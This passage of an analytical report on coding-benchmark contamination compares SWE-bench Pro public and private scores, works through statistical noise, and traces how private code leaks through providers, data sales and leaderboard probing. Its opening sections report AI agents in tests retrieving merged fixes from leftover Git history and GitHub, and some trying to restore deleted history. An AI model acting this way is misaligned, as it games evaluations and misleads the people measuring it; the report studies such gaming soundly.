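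The restrictions also removed legitimate help, such as online documentation and old commits. Opus 4.6's scores barely changed, which suggests that this help made little difference, although newer models may rely on it more.

Agents retrieved many answers that they could have worked out for themselves. If the 731 runs Cursor reviewed are the ones behind Opus 4.8's score of 87.1%, the model passed about 400 tasks after retrieving the fix. It passed only about 100 fewer tasks under the restrictions, so it could apparently solve three quarters of those 400 unaided. SWE-Bench Pro V2 reports a similar result for one model, which had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. It still solved 237 of them (68%) when GitHub was blocked.

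Even frequent lookups therefore add little to a score if the agent would have solved most of those tasks anyway. That could be why Opus 4.6 searched the history often in one test but lost less than a point in another, though the two tests may also have differed in harness and instructions.

Some of the 114 solutions that did not hold up may have failed by chance, since agents don't solve the same tasks every time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* cites a separate repair of the benchmark in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after leakage was blocked, while only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large imbalance.

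The rescoring method makes a large difference. When rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests automatically failing the runs in which it occurs. Applying this to Opus 4.8's successful lookups on SWE-bench Pro would lower its score to about 32%, compared with 73.0% when Cursor reran it under restrictions. The 73.0% figure is a better estimate of the model's programming ability. The 32% figure penalises it for consulting a public fix, which a working programmer might sensibly do, so CAISI also recommends stating the rules in the task instructions.

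Outsiders can't make such corrections without the logs or a clear account of the test conditions. CAISI had to read other evaluators' published logs to learn that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access. Morph describes a team that asked Scale not to publish the team's SWE-bench Pro score of 570 out of 731, partly because 371 of the results contained traces of later public code or tests.

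### Leftover history in private code

The fixes to a private codebase aren't on the public web, so an agent can't find them with an ordinary search. Jain gives this as one reason Cursor prefers benchmarks built from non-public code, which let agents keep their usual tools. But when a company builds tasks from its own merged pull requests, its repository contains the answers, and they will be in the test environment too unless someone removes them.

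At Superconductor, 49 agents retrieved a solution. Most got it through Git, but 12 used GitHub's search and command-line tools, which can reach a private repository if the test environment has the company's login. xAI's Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49 cases, in 30 runs. Superconductor then deleted the later Git history, blocked GitHub and ran the tests again. Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting in Cursor fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so some of this movement may be chance. The new logs contained no trace of the merged solutions, though two agents tried to download the missing history.

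## Private company codebases as test sets

Company code is unpublished, so model developers can't collect it by crawling public repositories, and agents can't look up its fixes online. The best-documented benchmark that uses such code is SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in September 2025. Scale publishes models' scores on both public and private code. Models do worse on the private code, but it is hard to say why, because the private tasks also differ from the public ones in other ways.

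### From repository to benchmark

*SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Scale got the code by approaching startups and buying their engineering repositories. The paper also mentions formal partnerships with them, and Scale's launch post for the benchmark says the code came from Scale's internal assets. These may all describe the same deals.

SWE-bench started from issues and pull requests, but a startup's records are often less tidy, so Scale works from the commit history. It takes two consecutive commits and gives the agent the code from the older one. The newer commit's changes to test files become the hidden tests, and its other changes become the gold patch. Scale keeps the pair if the newer commit fixes a bug or adds a feature and the tests confirm the change, as in SWE-bench. It discards very small edits, and the remaining gold patches average 107 lines across four files.

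A commit message may be missing or only a few words long, so people have to write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. If the tests depend on particular function or class names, the writers list those too, which avoids the problem that `get_annotation` caused in SWE-bench Verified. In one public task, the agent must add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements include the new function's name, `stage_from_google_books`, and a rule that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one result.

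Without these additions, when agents were given only the problem statement, GPT-5's resolve rate on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Scale attributes the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. But the requirements also tell the agent what to build, so they probably make the tasks easier too. If the private tasks had less thorough write-ups than the public ones, that alone would lower the private scores.

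Engineers then package each project with the software it needs, so it runs the same way on any machine. They run the tests on the gold patch several times and drop tasks with inconsistent results. Reviewers also remove tests that are irrelevant to the task or too broad. Repeated runs in the same week can't catch every fault. Scale later removed outdated tests from *SWE-Bench Pro*, including some that passed only in 2025, according to its release notes.

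The benchmark has three parts, each with its own access rule:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Are the tasks public? | Are the scores public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 copyleft repositories | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other copyleft repositories | No | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private startup codebases | No | Yes |

Scale chose copyleft code for the first two parts, hoping that developers would avoid training on it. According to the paper, each repository contributes 50 to 100 tasks, but this can't be true of the commercial part, which has 276 tasks from 18 codebases, an average of about 15 each.

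### Public and commercial scores

Scale AI produced its first scores with SWE-agent, limiting each task to 50 turns and $2, according to its notes on reproducing the *SWE-Bench Pro* results. In the table below, the public column comes from Scale AI's first leaderboard and the commercial column from the paper. The last column is calculated as if every task were independent.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
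|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points | 1.4 |

In its paper, Scale attributes the gap to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases. In its launch post, it calls the gap a critical finding about how models handle novel problems, and treats the commercial score as a measure of "true generalization". The scores don't show whether the gap comes from harder code or unfamiliar code.

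According to the *SWE-Bench Pro* results page, Scale later reran some models on the public tasks with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, and GPT-5 at high effort rose from 25.9% to 41.8%. The looser limits alone added 16 to 25 points. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months, but the starting score was measured under the earlier limits, so some of that gain may not reflect better models.

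The commercial leaderboard still contains old capped results. The next table lists the public scores on Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard in October 2026 beside the commercial scores that Morph copied from Scale's private leaderboard to its own *SWE-Bench Pro* page on 14 September. The last column shows whether the two runs are comparable.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap | Run conditions |
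|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | Same harness |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | Same harness |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | Same harness |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | Same harness |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 32.2% | 13.9 | Apparently different harnesses |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 | Commercial turn limit not stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% | 18.0% | 25.3 | Commercial turn limit not stated |
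| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 14.9% | 26.9 | Different limits and effort |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 | Different limits |

Morph calls Opus 4.5's drop in score from the public set to the commercial set the sharpest in its table, but three other models in the table drop further. For two of them, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the table compares uncapped public scores with capped commercial scores from 2025. With the same limits on both sets, Sonnet 4's gap is 8.5 points instead of 33.6. GPT-5's two scores also come from different effort settings, one high and one medium.

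Opus 4.5's public score is on Scale's own leaderboard, and its commercial score matches Morph's copy. The drop from public to commercial is also far too large to be chance. But from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the public score rose by 6 points and the commercial score by nearly 24, which is odd for consecutive models. Opus 4.6 ran in the newer mini-swe-agent harness, though Scale found that the two harnesses gave comparable results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the harness is probably not the main reason. A turn limit is more likely, since lifting the limits added 25 points to Sonnet 4's public score. If Opus 4.5 ran on the commercial tasks under the old limits and Opus 4.6 did not, that could account for nearly all of the jump. Scale would have to publish the limits for each commercial run to settle this.

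The four models that ran in the same harness on both sets give the best current estimate of the gap. They lose 4.8 to 15.7 points, or 10.2 on average. Leakage during the test may still have affected these scores, because Opus 4.6 has exploited leftover Git history in this harness.

### What a gap can show

Let p be the rate at which a model would solve the public tasks without contamination, and p′ the rate at which it solves the private ones. The earlier formula for inflation then gives

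gap = c(q − p) + (p − p′)

The first term is the effect of contamination on the public score. The second is the difference in difficulty, which can be positive or negative. Opus 4.1's gap of 4.9 points could mean no contamination and private tasks that are 4.9 points harder, or 10 points of contamination and private tasks that are about 5 points easier.

A different mix of programming languages could produce such a gap by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that most models did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages of web applications. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks in the first pair of languages and 15% in the second, and has seen none of them. It scores 22.5% on a public set split evenly between the two pairs, but 18% on a private set where 80% of the tasks are in JavaScript and TypeScript. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as Opus 4.1's. Startups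 write a lot of web software, so a mix like this is plausible, but the paper breaks down results by language only for the public tasks, because Scale kept the commercial set out of its detailed analysis to avoid leaking it.

Resolve rates vary even more between individual projects. On some public repositories, every model resolved less than 10% of tasks, while on others some models resolved more than 50%. Private codebases may also have less documentation than open-source projects, which need to be understandable to strangers, because a startup's five engineers can rely on what they remember.

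Private code also removes the advantage a model gets from already knowing a project, which can raise its public score even without contamination. A model won't know a buyer's code either, and Morph recommends the commercial scores to companies choosing a model for a private codebase. These scores are probably a better guide than the public ones if the run conditions match and the buyer's code resembles the 18 startups' code.

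### How much of the gap is noise

For two separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference in scores is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For Opus 4.1, the standard error of the gap is √(0.227 × 0.773/731 + 0.178 × 0.822/276), or about 2.8 points. The gap of 4.9 points is 1.8 times as large. If the model were equally good at both kinds of task, chance would still produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The gaps for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 are more than three standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of individual tasks.

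This calculation treats the tasks as independent, as do the confidence intervals on Scale's leaderboards. But tasks from the same repository share a language, a layout and a set of conventions. If a model finds one task in a project hard, it will probably find the next one hard too. With m tasks per repository and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

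The public set averages 66 tasks per repository and the commercial set 15. A correlation of 0.05 between results on tasks from the same repository would multiply the variance of the public score by about 4.3 and that of the commercial score by about 1.7. This correlation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points in resolve rates between repositories, which is modest given the range that Scale reports. The standard error of Opus 4.1's gap would then rise from 2.8 to 4.4 points, making the gap barely larger than its standard error. GPT-5's gap of 8.4 points would go from more than three standard errors to about two.

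The correction matters for claims about private code in general, but not for claims about these particular tasks. For general claims, the sample is 11 public projects and 18 private ones, so adding more tasks from the same projects helps very little. All five of the original models scored lower on the commercial set, but their agreement doesn't strengthen a general claim because they all attempted the same tasks. If the 18 startups' code happened to be unusually hard, every model would score lower on it.

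Comparing two models' gaps removes some of the uncertainty about difficulty. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the commercial tasks than on the public ones, and Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower, on the same two sets in the same harness. If the commercial tasks were just harder, both models should have lost a similar amount. The difference of 10.9 points has a standard error of about 5, again treating tasks as independent. It could mean that exposure helped GPT-5.4 more on the public tasks. But GPT-5.4 may also be relatively weaker in the languages the startups use. This is also the widest difference among the four models in the table that ran under matching conditions, so it is more likely to be due to chance than a difference between two models chosen in advance.

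### The held-out tasks and the revised public set

Scale's held-out set should be closer in difficulty to the public set than the commercial set is, because its tasks come from the same kind of copyleft projects as the public ones and went through the same process. It is also large, so for a model that solves half the tasks in each set, the difference between public and held-out scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the difference between public and commercial scores.

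The held-out set's source code and merged fixes are public, however, so a model trained on a crawl of GitHub could have seen the answers to both sets. Both scores would then be inflated, and the gap between them would be small. Comparing the scores can detect only the effect of publishing the benchmark, which lets developers train on the released task descriptions and tests or choose the model version that scores best on them.

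Models released before September 2025 would provide a baseline, because they were trained before the benchmark's files existed. Suppose an old model scores 2 points higher on the public set than on the held-out set, and for a new model the gap is 9 points. The 2 points reflect a difference in difficulty, and the other 7 are the likely effect of publication. No such figures are available. The 2025 paper reserved the held-out set for future checks on overfitting, and in October 2026 Scale's leaderboard page still stated that the results for that set would not be published there. Scale doesn't appear to have published them anywhere else.

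On 22 September 2026, Scale replaced the public set with SWE-Bench Pro V2, which has 642 tasks from the same number of repositories as before. According to Morph, all 642 reference solutions pass their tests, and Scale has marked out a difficult subset called HARD-51. The dataset's download page now supplies V2 by default, so anyone reproducing an older score has to request the original 731 tasks by name.

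The revision makes the public and commercial scores harder to compare. OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were faulty. Scale repaired or removed faulty public tasks but did not revise the commercial set. If the commercial tasks have similar faults, a model will score higher on the repaired public set even if neither set was in its training data. For example, a model that can solve 90% of sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 90% on a fully repaired set and 63% on a set in which 30% of the tasks are broken, a gap of 27 points without any contamination. Commercial scores should therefore be compared with scores on the original 731 public tasks until Scale revises the commercial set in the same way.

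### Real-SWE and repeated runs

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a newer benchmark built entirely on private code, which the company licensed from businesses that use it in production. The codebases include an events app with more than 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements. The task instructions are short, so the agent must find the details in the code and in connected tools such as the workplace chat program Slack.

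In one task, an invoicing system has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent has to find out which rule applies to each business, query a simulated version of the tax service and report settled invoices to it. If the service rejects an address, the system must report the problem and still issue the invoice. Few SWE-bench tasks involve this much interaction with other systems.

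Specific Labs ran eight models, each in a harness such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, on ten tasks. Each model attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of 80 runs (38.8%), and GPT-6 Astra came second with 27 (33.8%). GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

Eighty runs on ten tasks provide much less information than single runs on 80 different tasks. Fable 5.1 could have reached 31 successes by solving three tasks every time, a fourth task seven times and the other six never, or by solving nine tasks three times each and the tenth four times. In the first case, the result depends almost entirely on which ten tasks Specific Labs chose. Replacing one task the model never solves with one it always solves would raise the score by 10 points.

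If ρ is now the correlation between runs on the same task, the effective number of independent runs is

80 / (1 + 7ρ)

| Correlation between runs on a task | Effective number of runs | Standard error of a 38.8% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 5.4 points |
| 0.25 | 29 | 9.0 points |
| 0.5 | 18 | 11.6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 15.4 points |

More runs per task would not help much. With a correlation of 0.5, going from eight runs per task to 80 would reduce the standard error only from 11.6 points to 11.0, while spreading the original 80 runs over 80 tasks would reduce it to 5.4.

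All eight models attempted the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the individual scores. But Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by only four runs, and a single task that one model usually solves and the other doesn't could account for that lead. The models also ran in different harnesses, so the ranking compares combinations of model and harness, not models alone. Specific Labs chose this setup because companies use models that way.

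Real-SWE's low scores are not evidence that contamination caused models' high scores on public benchmarks. Real-SWE has no matching public tasks, and it differs from SWE-bench Pro in its instructions, tools and harnesses as well as its code. A model might do just as badly on an open-source invoicing system with equally brief instructions.

### Private tasks from public code

Some benchmarks keep their tasks private but draw them from public code. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, keeps half of its tasks private, but all of them come from open-source repositories. A model developer can't train on the private task descriptions or tests, but could well have trained on the code and the merged fixes. The private half therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as Scale's held-out set, and can naturally be compared with the public half.

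Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) innovates mainly in its instructions and grading. It criticises SWE-bench Pro for over-specified instructions, citing the Google Books task, whose text runs to about 6,000 characters and mentions some 39 names from the code. Senior SWE-Bench instead describes features as a colleague might in a message. Because agents can then build a feature in many ways, another AI agent follows recipes written by experts to produce tests that fit each submission. This avoids rejecting a solution because of a function name, but it makes the score depend on a second model's work.

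DeepSWE, which the data company Datacurve released in May 2026, has 113 problems in five languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, says the problems come from private codebases. This is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's own account of the benchmark, so DeepSWE's scores shouldn't count as results on private company code. This matters because the article also reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its model rankings.

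Datacurve promoted DeepSWE partly on the quality of its grading. According to VentureBeat, the company's audit of SWE-bench Pro found that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. In one case, an agent's correct solution failed because the tests tried to import a helper function that existed in the original solution but not in the agent's. The overall share of wrong grades must lie between 8.5% and 24%, and would be about 16% if half of the solutions were correct. Morph mistakenly puts it at about a third by adding the two rates, which apply to different groups of solutions.

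Grading errors also affect the gap between public and private scores. At Datacurve's rates, a model whose true resolve rate is t would receive a score of

0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t

If both sets had these error rates, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6.75 points. If the tests for the private code were stricter, the gap would look wider than it is. Datacurve had a commercial interest in finding faults in a competitor's benchmark, although OpenAI's separate audit also found many.

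### Companies that test on their own work

A company can avoid having to find representative code by using its own. Scale similarly advises engineering managers in its launch post that the only true measure of an agent is how it performs on their internal repositories. Superconductor used its own code for the audit described earlier.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, introduced Ramp SWE-Bench in June 2026, using its own private code. AI models have written much of that code. Port's *Inside the Software Factory* reports that Ramp's coding agent, Inspect, was producing about 75% of the company's merged pull requests by May 2026. If a benchmark takes its tasks from recent pull requests, an AI agent will have written many of its gold patches. The tests may then fit the way the underlying model writes code, which would give that model and closely related ones an advantage.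 A benchmark could avoid this by taking tasks from before the company adopted the agent, or by reporting separate scores for human-written and AI-written patches.

Other companies build their test material from scratch. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes the benchmark Replit uses to choose models for its platform, where customers create software by instructing an agent. The benchmark consists of 17 web products modelled on well-known software. An agent builds each product through a series of feature requests, 241 in all, and a second agent then tests the finished product in a browser. Replit has released eight of the products and held out nine. The models may have been trained on material about the software that the products imitate, but there is no merged fix for them to have memorized.

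A build passes only if it passes all its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Each product has 32 plans on average, so if each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, only about 52% of builds would pass them all. A private benchmark this strict can give low scores even to models that pass nearly every plan, so a low score alone doesn't indicate that the public benchmarks were contaminated.

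AI laboratories also use unpublished tests, such as the internal benchmarks Anthropic cited for Mythos Preview. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it said it was building new, uncontaminated evaluations. A laboratory can check its own training data for these tasks, which an outside company can't do. But the laboratory can also tune a model to its internal tests over many rounds of development, which raises the score even if no task enters the training data.

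A company's own test may also show that other decisions matter more than the choice of model. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?* summarises a study of real requests from developers working in a large private repository. A richer harness raised the share of solved requests more than switching models did. Extra files explaining the codebase helped only when the agent's tools were weak.

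Most in-house test sets are small, which makes it hard to tell two similar models apart. When both models attempt the same n tasks once each, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the difference in their scores. If there are d such tasks, the standard error of that difference is roughly √d / n. This is 17 percentage points for ten tasks with three disagreements, and 5.5 points for 100 tasks with 30 disagreements. A company with ten tasks can therefore detect that a model is very poor on its code, but it can't choose between two good models.

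### What the benchmark makers sell

Most of these benchmarks also serve as marketing for the companies that publish them. Scale's launch post ends with an offer to match customers with experts who can relieve their "data bottleneck", and both Snorkel AI and Datacurve sell data to AI developers. All three benefit if developers believe that models still fail on realistic code and need better training material. Specific Labs holds licences to the kind of private code that such training would require. Scale also ranks models from Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025 and whose Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale's leaderboards.

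Companies that sell coding tools have different incentives. Replit needs to know which models work on its platform, so a misleading benchmark would cost it money, but a demanding one is also good publicity. Ramp (2026) has begun offering Inspect to outside customers through an early-access programme. Morph's page, the source for the 2026 commercial scores, also advertises a code-search tool. Morph says the tool adds about two points on SWE-bench Pro, which is less than the margin of error on any score in the commercial table.

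## Why private test sets are hard to keep private and hard to check

A private codebase protects a benchmark only as long as the code stays out of training data. But an evaluator usually has to send the code to the company that built the model being tested, and many other people will have handled it before then. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faulty tests or confirming a published score.

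### Points of exposure

The tasks in the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro come from ordinary work at startups. *SWE-Bench Pro* lists three sources for this code: companies that Scale AI acquired, startups founded by Scale employees, and codebases bought through data partnerships. In each case, founders and former staff may still have copies on old laptops or hosting accounts. They may also have used AI coding tools while writing the code, so parts of it could have reached a model developer before the benchmark existed.

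Next, engineers write the problem statement and requirements, and check the tests. They see both the task and the gold patch, so a leak at this stage would do the most damage. An engineer who pastes the task into a personal chatbot account might include the gold patch too. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, puts its suppliers of test prompts under strict non-disclosure terms and does not share the prompts widely even within its own working groups.

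The evaluator's servers hold the repository, the hidden tests, the gold patch and the agents' logs, which quote the code at length. The harness may keep copies too. Claude Code, one of the harnesses used for Real-SWE, saves session transcripts in plain text on the machine where it runs, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. An evaluator can't publish these logs without publishing the code they quote. Outsiders therefore can't check a private benchmark the way CAISI checked SWE-bench Verified, when it learned from other evaluators' logs that they had run their tests offline.

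Whenever an agent opens a file, the harness sends the contents to the model provider, usually with the rest of the conversation so far. By the end of the run, the provider has received the problem statement, the requirements, every file the agent read and the model's attempted fix. It does not receive the hidden tests or the gold patch (the reference solution) if the evaluator grades the submission on its own machines. However, a strong model's attempt may be just as useful for training as the reference solution.

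Checking the logs with another AI model can also expose the answer. CAISI's AI reviewers were more reliable when they had the reference solution, but an evaluator who gives that solution to a model hosted by an AI company also shares it with the company.

The risk of a leak accumulates because the evaluator has to test every model on the leaderboard. If each test had a 1% chance of putting the code into someone's training data, the chance of at least one leak in 30 tests would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that tests are independent, which repeated tests with the same provider are not. A leak is permanent, and a benchmark that has stayed private for one year may still leak the next.

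### What providers store and train on

Researchers paid little attention to this route at first. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first year after the models' release. Much of this data went through the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms let it use conversations to improve its models. The estimate covers what OpenAI received under those terms but doesn't show how much it used for training.

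The terms now depend mainly on the type of account. For services that handle code, the providers' own pages set out these rules:

| Service and account | Training on customers' code | Storage of prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs by default |
| Anthropic API, most models | Only with express permission | Not by default, though some features store data |
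| Anthropic API, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and their updates | Only with express permission | At least 30 days by default |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | If the user's training setting is on | 5 years if the setting is on, 30 days if it is off |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Unless the user opts out | – |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | Set by the customer's agreement |

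Programs, including harnesses, send requests to a model through an API. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since 1 March 2023, but it may still store the data. A customer that wants OpenAI to store nothing needs approval for zero data retention, and some services are not eligible for it. These include the Evals service, which is designed for testing models, and the Batch service, which handles large numbers of requests. Both store data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* page lists a similar exception for batch requests, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days.

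Anthropic has stricter data storage rules for its strongest models, including Fable 5.1, which came first on Real-SWE, than for its older ones. It requires at least 30 days of data storage for these models because some misuse shows up only across many requests, according to its *Covered Models* page. The rule applies even when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform the data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their "own internal business applications", but it isn't clear that this would cover an evaluator testing them on other companies' code.

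Both companies are developing alternatives that keep the data under the customer's control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sending any warnings to the customer's staff for review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system in which OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk. These arrangements would suit private benchmarks, but the model still has to process the code on the provider's side.

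Anthropic may also keep Claude Code sessions for up to two years if they are flagged for suspected misuse, even when the customer has zero data retention. A benchmark task about a security flaw could plausibly trigger such a flag, since the agent has to study the flaw to fix it.

Individual accounts are a more likely route into training data than business ones. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on data from individual Copilot plans unless the user opts out. It does not train on the stored files in private repositories (code "at rest"), but Copilot reads the code around the user's cursor as they work, and GitHub can use those snippets even if the repository is private. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to share the data with Microsoft, its parent, but not with outside model providers for their own training.

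A startup's former developers may not remember which account or settings they used. Even if a company has zero data retention with Anthropic, it does not cover a developer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account. With a coding editor, another company also handles the code. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, when Privacy Mode is on, Cursor promises not to train on customers' code and has zero-retention agreements with the model providers, again with an exception for suspected abuse.

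Evaluators can't verify these promises, but the providers have strong reasons to keep them. A company caught training on business customers' code would risk far more than it could gain from a better benchmark score. An accidental leak, or one through an individual account, seems more likely than a deliberate breach.

### The trade in private code

AI developers also buy private code to train on. They look for real products with several contributors and a long history, which is also what benchmark makers want. In December 2025 the data company Turing announced that it was acquiring full repositories, design documents and test logs from defunct startups. It described the result in its *AGI Advance* (2025) newsletter as a "pretraining and benchmarking corpus". Its competitor Labelbox wrote in *From dormant codebases to lasting value* (2026) that it uses such code both to train and to evaluate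 AI systems.

Turing's *AGI Advance* (2026) newsletter lists the prices Turing pays for codebases. A modern codebase earns $1,000 per pull request, up to $10,000 in total. Older systems, in languages such as COBOL, typically earn $10,000 to more than $100,000. Documents such as tickets and specifications earn $50 each if they come with the code. SWE-bench tasks are built from pull requests, so a buyer of these codebases may be getting a benchmark's questions and answers in a convenient form.

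Sellers offer workplace messages as well as code. Gizmodo, citing Forbes, reported that failed startups were selling employees' emails and Slack messages for up to $100,000, and that AI developers use this kind of data to build simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. Developers often discuss a bug and its fix in these messages, so they could reveal a benchmark task even if the code was never sold.

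Only a contract stops a company from selling the same code twice. In *Would you license your old/dead codebase as AI training data for $10k?*, a sales post for the broker HUD AI, Hansel_hud_gtm_guy tells founders they keep ownership and can license a codebase to more than one buyer. The post also suggests a licence that the owner could revoke at any time. Revoking it might stop further use of the files but would not remove what a model had already learned from them.

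Benchmarks built on licensed code are more exposed to this than those built on purchased code. The businesses that licensed their code for Real-SWE still use it, so they could also license it to an AI developer unless their agreement with Specific Labs forbids it. Scale bought some of its codebases outright, which should give it more control, but a purchase doesn't undo an earlier licence or delete the copies that former staff have.

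A benchmark maker would want the seller to guarantee that it has never licensed the code for training, promise not to do so later, and delete its remaining copies. It would also need a record of the AI tools the developers used. Such terms are hard to enforce. These deals are usually confidential, and Labelbox promises its sellers no public attribution, so the benchmark maker may never learn of a second sale. If the seller is a defunct startup, there may be nobody left to sue. The date of a sale also matters, because code sold in 2026 can't have affected the score of a model trained in 2025.

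A data company that supplies both training sets and benchmarks can avoid selling its benchmark tasks as training data by assigning each codebase entirely to one use or the other. Splitting the tasks within a codebase would protect the benchmark less, because training on a project's code can raise a model's score on other tasks from that project, as the experiments with Django and SymPy suggested.

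Even a codebase that nobody has leaked or sold will contain code that resembles AI models' training data. Developers copy functions from open-source libraries and answers from forums, and AI models now write much of their code. For example, a startup might build its product on a modified copy of an open-source project and later apply that project's fix for a bug. If a benchmark maker turns the commit containing that fix into a task, the gold patch is already public. Searching a public code collection such as The Stack v3 for the lines the patch adds would catch many of these cases.

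Copied code also makes it hard to prove a leak. BenchChecker's repository test flagged some projects that were newer than the models, apparently because they reused older code. The test could flag a startup's private repository for the same reason.

### Leakage through scores

A model developer can gain an advantage on a private benchmark without seeing any of its tasks, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by having users choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Trask and colleagues cite the case, without naming Meta, as evidence that benchmark manipulation is an urgent problem.

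Chance alone gives the best of many versions an inflated score. Suppose that k versions all have the same true resolve rate p on n tasks, and that r is the correlation between the scores of any two versions. The expected inflation of the best score is about

a × √(p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n)

where a depends on k and is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. With 27 versions, 276 tasks and p = 0.5, the best score would be about 6 points too high if the versions succeeded and failed independently. Versions of the same model tend to solve the same tasks, so a correlation of 0.75 may be more realistic, and the inflation would then be about 3 points.

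Repeated testing does more harm if developers use each result to decide what to change next. They can keep the changes that raise the hidden score and drop the rest, until the model is tuned to those particular tasks. Each total score gives them only a little information. A test with 276 tasks has 277 possible totals, so each total carries at most about 8 bits, whereas a list of which tasks passed and failed carries up to 276 bits. Evaluators should therefore avoid giving developers results for individual tasks.

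Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism (2015) limits what a leaderboard reveals by publishing a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points and the published best is 51%. If the developer's next three versions score 52%, 49% and 53%, the leaderboard shows 51% each time, so the developer can't tell which small changes helped. If a later version scores 55%, it beats 51% by more than the margin, and the leaderboard shows 54% because the mechanism rounds scores to a multiple of the margin.

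Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score stays within a constant multiple of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

after k submissions on n test items, even if the developer adapts each submission to the earlier results. The error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but the guarantee needs a large test set. For 27 submissions and 276 tasks, and with the constant set to 1, the expression gives about 32 percentage points. To bring it down to 3 points would take around 600,000 tasks. The actual error would usually be much smaller than this worst case, but for a private coding benchmark the mechanism is a sensible precaution rather than a real guarantee.

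The mechanism also depends on the leaderboard recording every attempt under the developer's name. It can't correct for versions tested through other accounts, or for private results that a developer never publishes. *LLM Olympiad*, a 2026 paper on sealed tests, similarly points out that closed benchmarks do not remove the incentive to iterate in private and disclose only favourable results.

### Faults that outsiders cannot find

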